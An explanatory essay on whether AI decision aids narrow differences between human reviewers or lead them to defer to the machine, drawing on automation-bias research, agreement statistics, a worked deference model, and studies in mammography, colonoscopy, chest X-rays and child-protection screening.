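# AI-assisted review: does it even out quality between reviewers, and does it make them defer to the machine?

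## What would it mean for AI to standardise review?

In AI-assisted review, a machine ranks, flags, scores or pre-judges items and a person decides. The items may be X-rays, exam scripts, prescriptions, calls to a child protection hotline or pictures uploaded to a website. "Reviewer" means whoever makes or confirms the decision on an item, such as a radiologist, an examiner, a call screener or a moderator. Reviewers are aided when they can see the machine's output and unaided otherwise.

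A newcomer and a reviewer with twenty years in the job will often decide the same file differently, and so will two veterans, though less often. Organisations that bring in review software commonly hope it will narrow these differences. Critics expect reviewers to accept the machine's answer and stop examining the files themselves. Both can happen at once, since reviewers who copy the software's answers will make more similar decisions.

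### Four forms of help

The lightest form of help is a ranked queue, in which the machine sorts the waiting items and the reviewer starts at the top. In a hospital, software can move a scan with signs of an urgent problem up the radiologist's list. The US regulatory definition of one class of such software, reproduced in Innolitics' *Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions*, limits it to triage and notification. The radiologist learns nothing from the image analysis except that the scan should come first. Prioritisation is the general term for using machine scores to decide which items are reviewed first, who reviews them, or how closely.

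A flag marks an item, or a spot within it, as a possible problem. In electronic prescribing systems, for example, an alert appears when a doctor enters a drug that clashes with another on the patient's chart, and the doctor decides whether to heed it.

An AI tool can give reviewers a numerical score for each item. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer the child maltreatment hotline decide which reports to pass on for investigation. Since 2016 they have had a risk score from a statistical model that the county built on its child protection and service records.

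When a machine suggests a verdict, it proposes the decision itself. Many electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, print a diagnosis such as atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) with the trace. The clinician then confirms or overrules it.

The boundaries between these forms are loose, because the same score can be used to sort items into a queue or, with a threshold, to flag some of them. US device rules still make similar distinctions. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to the regulation of radiological devices, divides computer-assisted image software into triage, detection and diagnosis, which correspond fairly well to queue, flag and verdict.

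The hope that AI will even out differences between staff rests on everyone using the same model. Two call screeners may differ in how patiently they search a family's records and how they weigh what they find, but the model weighs the same records in the same way for both. A newcomer also has more to gain from a good second opinion than a veteran has, so the weakest reviewers should improve more than the strongest. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives the goal as better accuracy and consistency, and the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* mentions a wish to "reduce variability in staff decision-making". Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's designers, told LAist that the decision to investigate a family should not depend on which worker happens to get the case. However, the first impact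 evaluation found no noticeable effect on the screeners' consistency, according to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*.

### Ways of being right and wrong

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide to review quality when problems are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items contain real problems. A reviewer who finds 40 of them has a sensitivity (the share of real problems caught) of 80%. If the same reviewer correctly clears 900 of the 950 harmless items, their specificity (the share of harmless items correctly cleared) is about 95% and their accuracy is 94%. A colleague who clears all 1,000 items catches no problems but has a higher accuracy, 95%.

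When sensitivity rises, specificity usually falls. A reviewer who grows more suspicious catches more problems but also stops more harmless items. Two reviewers who are equally good at telling problems from harmless items can therefore disagree a good deal because one flags items more readily, and this explains some of the variation that organisations dislike.

Reviewers who use a machine can make two further kinds of mistake. They can act on a wrong verdict from the machine, which is an error of commission, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which is an error of omission. Both come from automation bias, the tendency to give the machine's output more weight than it deserves and neglect contrary evidence. The opposite fault is under-reliance, or giving the output less weight than its accuracy warrants, as when a pharmacist dismisses every alert from a good system.

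### Automation bias from the cockpit to the language model

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Airlines and safety agencies had automated cockpits to reduce human error, but a group around the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the automation was creating a new type of error. The group's paper, *Automation bias*, tested pilots of "glass cockpits", where screens replace the dials. Its definition covers omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

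Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Almost all the pilots shut an engine down anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

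*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the first direct comparison of aided with unaided performance. Eighty undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator, where they had to keep a symbol on a moving target, press a button at each waypoint on a map, and respond when a gauge entered the red zone. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended an action. The experimenters told this group that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

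Unaided students missed an average of 0.18 of the six silent events (3%), while aided students missed 2.44 (41%). Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet about 89% of the aided group's responses were correct, compared with 84% for the unaided group, so the overall score alone would favour using the monitor.

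In health care, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found the same two-sided effect with drug alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to alert them, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than a control group without alerts. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of machine-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. It predicts that language models will lead doctors both to accept wrong advice and to miss problems the models don't flag.

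The definition of automation bias has changed little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. They report growing evidence of it in work with generative AI, though its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, interface and accountability. Some policy writing defines it more loosely. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* mentions only users' tendency to rely too much on AI systems. The clause about contradictory information is worth keeping, because it may be sensible to rely heavily on a machine that is better than oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), makes this distinction by counting automation bias only where a pathologist first reached a correct answer alone and then abandoned it after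 wrong advice.

### Three meanings of "standardised"

When an organisation says its decisions have become more standardised since it brought in an AI tool, it may mean that its reviewers agree more often. It may also mean that the gap in accuracy between junior and senior staff has shrunk, or that fewer people receive a badly wrong decision.

Each can happen without the others. Two examiners who give every essay a B agree perfectly, however good or bad the essays are. A gap between juniors and seniors can close because the juniors improve or because the seniors get worse. Patients and families presumably care most about the worst decisions, which an average can hide. In Skitka's experiment, the average rose even though participants handled the events that the monitor missed much worse than before.

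Agreement is the easiest of the three to measure, because it needs no knowledge of the right answers. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians each read the same 20 traces of a baby's heart rate. Both call the same 6 traces abnormal and the same 11 normal, and they disagree on the other 3. Observed agreement is therefore 17 out of 20, or 0.85. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each labelled traces at random but at their usual rate. The first calls 30% of traces abnormal and the second 45%, so they would agree on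 "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 of cases and on "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55, which adds up to 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

A common scale labels agreement from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect" (from 0.81). *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement among readers of shoulder images, uses this scale but describes its categories as arbitrary.

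Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates, as it does in most review work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual points in peer reviews of Nature-family papers were correct. On 568 points written by human reviewers, the pairs agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 83%, roughly what two people get if each says "correct" nine times in ten. On points written by an AI, raw agreement was barely higher, at 87.6%, but kappa was 0.47. A low kappa may therefore reflect the dominance of one answer more than careless reviewing, and raw agreement may carry very little information. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend looking separately at agreement on the rarer category. For the two obstetricians, this was 80%, because 12 of their 15 combined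 "abnormal" calls were on cases they both called abnormal.

None of these statistics consults the truth. The obstetricians could be wrong together on all 17 traces and kappa would still be 0.69.

Showing reviewers the same suggestions can move them toward the same answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers tag quotations from community conversations in New York about Covid vaccines and local resources. Five workers tagged each quotation, choosing from 20 labels, and some saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how they were displayed. The share chosen by all five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the labels in advance. The number of quotations tagged with one theme, "basing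 decisions on data", rose from 4 to 19 among workers who saw the suggestions as text.

The same study shows how a model's score can rise when people copy its answers. Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the right labels while penalising wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. Because the task was a matter of interpretation and the workers were not specialists, we can't be certain that the aided labels were worse, but the rise in agreement is not evidence that they were better.

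### A worked example of deference

A simple calculation shows how much copying alone can standardise review. Suppose that, on a yes/no decision, an unaided novice is right on 70% of items, an unaided expert on 90%, and the machine on 90%. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another on the same item no more or less likely. Both reviewers now see the machine's verdict. On each item, each reviewer adopts it without an independent judgement with probability r = 0.8, and otherwise judges as accurately as before. The probability r is the deference rate.

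If m is the machine's accuracy and a the reviewer's own, aided accuracy is

r × m + (1 − r) × a

For the novice that is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 86%. For the expert it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 90%, the same as before. The gap between them falls from 20 percentage points to 4.

Agreement between the two also rises, from 66% to about 90%. Unaided, they are both right on 63% of items (0.7 × 0.9) and both wrong on 3% (0.3 × 0.1). With the machine's help, the novice is right on 94% of the items where the machine is right and the expert on 98%, so they agree on 92% of those items, which make up 90% of the total. On the 10% where the machine is wrong, they still agree on 73%, mostly because both have copied its mistake. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and equally easy to get wrong, kappa rises from 0.32 to about 0.81, or from "fair" to "almost perfect" on the verbal scale.

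This organisation has therefore standardised its review under the first two meanings. The novice's errors have fallen from 30% of items to 14%. But on items the machine gets wrong, the novice is now right only 14% of the time, against 70% unaided, and the expert only 18%, against 90%. Across all items, the chance that both are wrong has risen from 3% to about 7.2%.

That last figure matters to any organisation that relies on a second reviewer to catch the first one's mistakes. The expert would correctly judge nine in ten of the items the novice got wrong when working unaided, but only about half of them with AI assistance. The expert makes as many errors as before, but 82% of them are now the machine's errors, so they will cluster on whatever kind of item the machine handles badly.

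The machine's quality does not affect how much the gap narrows, because the aided gap equals (1 − r) times the unaided gap, and m cancels out. If a coin toss that both reviewers see replaced the machine, the gap would still fall to 4 points and agreement would be 83%, but both reviewers would be close to useless.

| | Unaided | 90% machine, uniform deference | Coin toss, uniform deference | 90% machine, selective deference |
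|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice right | 70% | 86% | 54% | 91.5% |
| Expert right | 90% | 90% | 58% | 94.5% |
| Gap in points | 20 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Agreement | 66% | 90% | 83% | 91% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 7.2% | 35% | 2.7% |
| Novice right when the machine is wrong | 70% | 14% | 14% | 42% |
| Expert right when the machine is wrong | 90% | 18% | 18% | 54% |

The last column drops the least realistic assumption, that reviewers defer as readily to a bad verdict as to a good one. It assumes instead that something about the bad verdicts looks wrong, so both reviewers adopt the machine's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. They defer on 85% of items, more than before, yet both beat the machine, and double errors fall slightly below the unaided level. Neither reviewer could beat the machine under uniform deference, because aided accuracy would then be an average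 of the machine's accuracy and the reviewer's own. A manager who tracked only agreement and the gap could hardly tell the last column from the second.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalises this distinction. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, which is r in the uniform case. It then compares real decision-makers with an ideal one who sees both recommendations and makes the best use of them. Any shortfall divides into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong items.

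Awkwardly, their definition implies that a novice who cannot tell the machine's good verdicts from its bad ones is under-relying at r = 0.8. The machine is right in about 79% of their disagreements, so this novice does best by always following it. The expert, who is exactly as accurate as the machine, scores 90% at any value of r. Both could therefore reasonably settle on r = 1. They would then agree on every item and the gap would be zero, but both would let through every mistake the machine makes. The harm comes from losing a second independent look, and it does not show up in either reviewer's own accuracy.

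The other assumptions also affect the result. Assuming independence understates how often the unaided pair both err, because in practice a blurred scan is hard for everyone to read. Deference adds more errors to the expert's work if the machine fails on items that people find easy than if it fails mainly where the expert would have failed too. The calculation also gives both reviewers the same r, whereas Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists leaned less on the machine. If the expert defers on 40% of items while the novice stays at 80%, double errors fall from 7.2% to about 4.3%. If the expert works under blind review, unable to see any earlier verdict from human or machine, double errors fall to 1.4%. This is lower than with no machine at all, because the novice keeps the benefit of the machine and the expert's judgement stays independent.

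Reviewers can agree more without copying the machine. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) compared people labelling ambiguous events in video with and without machine suggestions already in place. With the suggestions, annotators became more consistent with each other and stayed as close as before to the consensus baseline. The paper takes this as proof that they were checking and correcting the suggestions. They may well have been, but deference also leaves the average unchanged when the machine is about as good as the person. The expert in the example copies the machine four times in five and still scores 90%. Only the items the machine got wrong can distinguish checking from copying, and on those the expert drops from 90% to 18%.

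## Does AI bring less experienced readers of medical images up to expert level?

In the worked example, the machine brought the novice almost up to the expert's level. Medical imaging is a good field for checking whether this happens with real staff, because a biopsy or a panel of senior doctors can often provide the right answer.

### Generalists and breast specialists

The best evidence that AI narrows the gap between general and specialist radiologists comes from breast cancer screening in the United States, where general radiologists read about 70% of mammograms. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 general radiologists with 35 who had fellowship training in breast or women's imaging. The full study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, covers 577,742 mammograms from 109 sites.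 The baseline mammograms date from September 2021 to May 2022, when the radiologists had only older, non-AI detection aids. The others date from August to December 2022, after the practices had introduced an AI workflow.

The workflow has two stages. While the radiologist reads the mammogram, software draws boxes around suspicious spots and gives each a category of suspicion. If the radiologist does not recall the woman for further tests but the AI rates the examination as suspicious, a breast imaging expert also reviews it. DeepHealth, which makes the software, calls this second stage Safeguard Review.

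*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that generalists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations at baseline and 4.99 with the AI-assisted workflow. Specialists found 4.47 at baseline and 4.76 with the workflow, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

After adjusting for differences between patients and for the radiologists' years of experience and workload, McCabe and colleagues found no significant difference in cancer detection between specialists and generalists once both had the AI. This doesn't prove that the groups performed equally, but the estimate is fairly precise. With the AI, the specialists' odds of detecting a cancer were somewhere between 18% lower and 11% higher than the generalists'. At baseline, the specialists' detection rate had been about 19% higher, so they seem to have lost at least part of their lead.

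The generalists also recalled more women, 10.40%, up from 9.06%. Some of their gain may come from being more willing to recall women rather than from reading the images more accurately. But greater willingness alone would normally lower the share of recalls that turn out to be cancer, and this share rose from 3.38% to 3.89%, according to the company's own account (Axente, 2026, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*). Based on the adjusted rates, there were roughly eleven extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

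These generalists had a median of 19 years in the job, against 11 for the specialists, so "less experienced" doesn't quite describe them. The study tests whether AI can substitute for specialist training, and it provides little evidence about newcomers.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to the generalists. The reported rate is for the whole workflow, so it may include cancers that an expert found in the second stage. Hall reports that the study's authors acknowledge that generalists might also change whom they recall if they know an expert may look again. An accompanying editorial by Simone Schiaffino and Andrea Cozzi welcomed the results but questioned the efficiency of the second stage.

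Another weakness of this comparison over time is that no group of radiologists worked without the AI in the later months. Any other change between the two periods could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the software unless the statistical adjustment caught it. The patients might have differed in some unrecorded way, or the practices might have changed their routines. The specialists provide a check, though only a partial one because they had the AI too. A general rise in detectable cancers should have raised their rate as well as the generalists', but theirs rose by 0.29 per 1,000 and the generalists' by 1.23.

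The study also had no data on missed cancers, including those that surface between screening rounds, so it measures how many cancers the radiologists found but not their sensitivity. DeepHealth employs the lead author, which is a reason to want a replication by researchers with no commercial interest in the result.

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes another before-and-after comparison, with about 46,000 mammograms. Detection rose from 6.7 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000, which was not a significant change. This is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because with so few cancers the margin of error runs from a fall of about 1.2 per 1,000 to a rise of about 1.8, a range that includes a gain like that of McCabe's generalists.

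All these figures are group averages. Sixty generalists can catch up on average while the weakest of them stay where they were.

### Gains that experience does not predict

A chest X-ray experiment published in 2024 assessed 140 radiologists individually, using 324 patient cases and 15 diagnostic tasks, such as spotting an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. For each task, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the problem was present. Their error was the distance between that probability and the average given by five chest specialists with at least ten years' experience. Every radiologist read some cases with an AI model's probabilities on the screen and some without. The researchers randomised the order, so a general change over time can't explain the results, as it might in the mammography study.

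The effect of the AI varied considerably between radiologists. Across all tasks, it ranged from cutting a radiologist's average error by 1.4 points to raising it by 1.3. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

The researchers then tried to predict which radiologists would gain from AI. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict this, and a model that combined all three did no better. The radiologists it expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those it expected to gain less improved by 0.09. Yet the radiologists did differ. When the researchers split the group by actual improvement, the upper half had improved by 0.47 points and the lower half had got worse by 0.36.

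Radiologists who made large errors alone also did not consistently gain more from AI than those who made small ones, and their accuracy ranking stayed largely the same. When the researchers sorted the readings into five bands by the radiologist's unaided error, the average error with AI still rose from 8.0 points in the best band to 14.9 in the worst.

This result and the mammography result could both be right. The chest X-ray model supplied only probabilities, without boxes to show where the problem was, and no expert took a second look. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a radiologist's probabilities can move closer to the specialists' average without changing whether a patient is recalled. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt plans to give AI to junior staff on the assumption that they will benefit most.

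### How chance makes weak readers seem to gain most

Earlier studies, most of them smaller, had found that less experienced readers gained more from AI. The chest X-ray researchers give several possible reasons why their results differ, including their larger and more varied sample. They also show how easily a study can find a link between low skill and large gains when none exists.

The cause is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose that every radiologist in a large group is equally skilled and gets 80% of cases right on average, and that the AI is useless. Each reads 30 cases alone and 30 with the AI. On the unaided cases, the lower-scoring half will average about 74% and the higher-scoring half about 86%, purely by chance. With the AI, both halves will average about 80%. The "weak" readers will seem to have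 gained six points and the "strong" ones to have lost six, so the AI will seem to have closed a twelve-point gap that was only due to chance.

The same thing happens when researchers plot each reader's gain against unaided error. Let u be a reader's true unaided error, a the true aided error, and e the luck in the unaided measurement. The gain is unaided error minus aided error, so the luck enters both the baseline and the gain. The slope of the fitted line is then

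slope = [Cov(u − a, u) + Var(e)] / [Var(u) + Var(e)]

Here Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together. If the AI has the same effect on everybody, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still positive because Var(e) is in the numerator. If luck then varies as much between readers as skill does, the slope is 0.5. A reader whose measured error is 10 points higher than a colleague's would appear to gain 5 points more, purely by chance.

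The researchers dealt with this by split sampling. For each unaided case, they estimated the radiologist's skill from the other unaided cases and used the case itself only to calculate the gain. A lucky reading no longer affected both the skill estimate and the gain, so Var(e) dropped out of the numerator. It remained in the denominator, where it pulls the slope towards zero, so they estimated how much of the variation in scores was luck and scaled the slope back up.

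For comparison, they also ran the naive analysis, with the same cases on both sides. The slope was 0.36 and highly significant, which would have looked like clear evidence that weak readers gain most. With split sampling, the slope was still positive but not distinguishable from zero.

An organisation can make the same mistake if it tests its staff, introduces an AI tool and then reports the progress of whoever scored lowest. It can avoid this by grouping people by training or seniority, because luck on the test doesn't affect those groups, or by their scores on a separate test. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), researchers sorted 41 users of a skin-image training platform into low, medium and high experience by their scores on introductory levels, which they had to finish before the study began.

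### Colonoscopy

In an AI-assisted colonoscopy, software marks possible polyps on the screen while the endoscopist draws a camera back through the bowel. A common quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer.

There is decent evidence that junior endoscopists find more adenomas with AI software. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. The software raised the adenoma detection rate by 6.9 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms, a result they rated as moderate certainty. They found no difference for advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, but the evidence there was very thin.

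The analysis does not compare juniors with experts, so none of this shows that juniors are catching up. Altal and colleagues cite earlier pooled analyses from a wide range of clinical settings, in which the relative gain was 24% to 44%. These analyses differ in patients and software, but they show no sign that trainees benefit more than everyone else.

Experts do not always benefit, however. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with 914 patients, ten examiners with over ten years' experience had a detection rate of 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit, since its margin of error includes a gain of nearly 8 points, more than the trainees' average gain.

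In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed seven inexperienced endoscopists, who had each done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six experienced ones in the same clinics in Norway. The endoscopists carried out 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

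The inexperienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, while the experienced group's did not change significantly. After adjustment for patient differences, the inexperienced group's rate in the final phase was about the same as at the start, so ordinary learning on the job is unlikely to explain the rise. (Whether long use erodes skill is a separate question.)

At first sight this looks like novices catching up with experts. But the novices were ahead from the start. Pedersen and colleagues also give results for each endoscopist, from which the spread can be worked out:

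| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced group | 31.9% | 39.5% |
| Experienced group | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| Gap between groups, in points | 3.6 | 12.8 |
| Lowest individual rate | 11.6% | 13.0% |
| Highest individual rate | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Standard deviation across all 13, in points | 9.7 | 11.5 |

The gap between the groups more than tripled. On this measure, the inexperienced endoscopists had no shortfall for the software to make up. This doesn't mean they were better at the job, because the two groups saw different patients.

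The spread between individuals did not shrink either. It widened slightly, but that could easily be chance, since luck alone can move one endoscopist's rate by 4 or 5 points over about 100 examinations. Among the inexperienced endoscopists, the one with the lowest starting rate gained about one point, while three nearer the middle gained 10 to 14.

A tiny American study shows the same problem more starkly. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* covers a family doctor and two general surgeons who do colonoscopies at a rural medical centre. Their collective adenoma detection rate rose from 30.1% to 35.8%, but the standard deviation between them also rose, from 1.2 to 4.1 points. The surgeon with the highest starting rate gained nine points and the one with the lowest gained two, though three people are too few to establish a pattern.

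### Skin lesions and other images

Less experienced readers catch up most in skin cancer diagnosis. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% for generalists and from 84.2% to 86.3% for expert dermatologists. On these figures, generalists with AI catch a larger share of cancers than experts with AI.

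But the generalists' specificity fell by 6.3 points, while the experts' held steady or improved. In a clinic where 20 of every 1,000 lesions are cancerous, the generalists would catch about 6 more cancers and raise about 62 more false alarms per 1,000 lesions. That may be a good trade, but it isn't expert-level diagnosis. The underlying studies used curated images instead of an ordinary mix of patients, and the review reports group averages, so it's unknown how much performance varied within each group.

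*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study from Singapore, found a smaller effect without this drawback. With AI, sensitivity rose from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior residents, from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior residents, and from 68.5% to 70.5% for consultants. Specificity did not fall in any group, so the residents had become better at telling cancers from harmless findings.

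The gap in sensitivity between the juniors and the consultants shrank from 11.6 points to 8.9, and the gap between the senior residents and the consultants shrank from 13.1 to 6.4. Both groups with AI were still less sensitive than the consultants without it. The consultants' gain was not statistically significant, but it could have been as large as 6.4 points, so it is uncertain whether the gap narrowed for the juniors. These figures are also group averages.

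Studies that measure agreement between readers are rarer, and their results are mixed. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five doctors read children's hip images with and without AI. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two readers), rose from 0.49 to 0.61 with AI. Accuracy also improved, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen fracture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy hip. The three junior readers' average rose from 0.735 to 0.818, while the two senior radiologists scored above 0.86 without AI. The doctors therefore read more accurately as they agreed more, though some of the added agreement may have come from copying the AI.

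Results for prostate MRI are less encouraging. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) tested commercial software with radiologists of varying experience and found that each reader's consistency was almost the same with the software as without it (kappa 0.58 and 0.57). An earlier study of the same software found that agreement between readers rose from 0.22 to 0.36. That study used an older scoring system and took the consensus of experienced radiologists as the right answer, so the two studies are hard to compare.

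*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found 13 studies with usable results for individual readers. In several, less experienced readers benefited more. In one, with 18 readers looking for lung nodules, those with under five years' experience reached a sensitivity similar to colleagues with ten or more. But many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience, so a comparison of "juniors" and "seniors" may be a comparison of two people.

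### When the gap narrows

AI can bring readers up to expert level only if they are weaker than experts at the skill the software supports. Years in the job are a poor guide to whether a reader has this gap, as the long-serving generalists in the mammography study and the high-scoring novices in Norway show.

The weaker readers must then gain enough more than the stronger ones. If the AI helps some people more than others but the gains have nothing to do with skill, the spread between readers grows. In terms of each reader's error,

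Var(aided error) = Var(unaided error) + Var(gain) − 2 × Cov(unaided error, gain)

so the spread shrinks only when the covariance exceeds half the variance of the gains. The figures from the chest X-ray experiment allow a rough estimate. If gains there were unrelated to skill, the standard deviation of the radiologists' errors would have grown by about 8%. For the spread to shrink, a radiologist with 10 points more unaided error than a colleague would have had to gain at least 0.8 points more. The experiment can't rule out a link of that size, since its slope was positive but uncertain. It does rule out treating the narrowing as automatic.

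In the worked example, the gap between the reviewers narrowed automatically because both deferred to the machine equally often. Real radiologists evidently vary more in how they use its advice. Some may ignore good predictions or follow bad ones, whatever their skill.

AI can narrow the gap without bringing less experienced readers up to expert level. The residents in Singapore and the junior readers of hip images improved but still fell short of what their seniors achieved alone. In mammography, generalists matched the experts, but a breast expert rechecked suspicious cases, so a hospital that buys only the detection software may not get McCabe's result. On skin images, generalists had higher sensitivity than the experts but raised more false alarms.

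A hospital also can't tell from a staff list which radiologists will benefit from AI. The chest X-ray researchers recommend testing each radiologist with and without the AI, on cases similar to the hospital's own, before deciding who should use it.

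## Does AI make reviewers outside medicine more alike?

Staff who screen reports of child abuse rarely learn whether they judged a report correctly, whereas radiologists often eventually learn whether a shadow was cancer. If screeners pass a report on and the investigator finds nothing, the family may be safe or the investigator may have missed something. If they close the report, usually nobody visits. Because individual accuracy is so hard to measure, researchers have mostly studied whether showing staff a risk score changes their decisions or improves outcomes for children. Neither result directly shows whether two screeners who see the score would treat the same family alike.

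### Two randomised trials in child protection

The more detailed trial took place in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomised 4,681 children by household, so that staff could see a risk score for some families but not others. A family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

In this county, teams make the decision. Three or four teams of about five people, drawn from a pool of about 170 workers, meet each weekday morning. They discuss each report until they agree on whether to "screen it in", which means sending an investigator. They screen in about 30% of reports.

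For families in the group with scores, one team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool after the team had heard the allegation. It gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The screen also showed the predicted probability, from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score. The model relied mostly on the family's earlier contact with child protection, which workers could look up themselves. It did not use the new allegation, and its scores came without explanations.

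Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A broader index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the authorities moved to foster care during the trial scored only 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than the others.

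The meeting notes show that teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could, but they did not simply follow it. With or without the score, they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones. Access to the score changed which children they investigated, but not how many. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the screened-in children when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Among the children screened out, those whose teams had access to the score later had fewer of the worrying hospital visits.

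Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams some of the work of searching a family's history, which left them more attention for how the new allegation fitted into it. They support this with the teams' notes, where teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody, and used words about timing such as "new" or "prior", each about 4 percentage points more often. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The explanation is plausible, but the changes in wording are small and can't show what the workers were thinking.

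The trial provides little evidence about differences between workers because team membership changed from day to day, the researchers had no demographic data on the workers, and the main results compare children, not workers. Grimon and Mills did compare larger teams with smaller ones, but could not tell statistically whether the score reduced harm more in one group than the other.

They come closest to measuring consistency when they compare how teams treated similar families. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, the rates were comparable. The size of this apparent gain in even-handedness is very uncertain because the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Also, teams that each treat Black and white families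 alike can still differ greatly in how strict they are.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. In this trial, supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and the score appeared alongside the standard case records. Access to the score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

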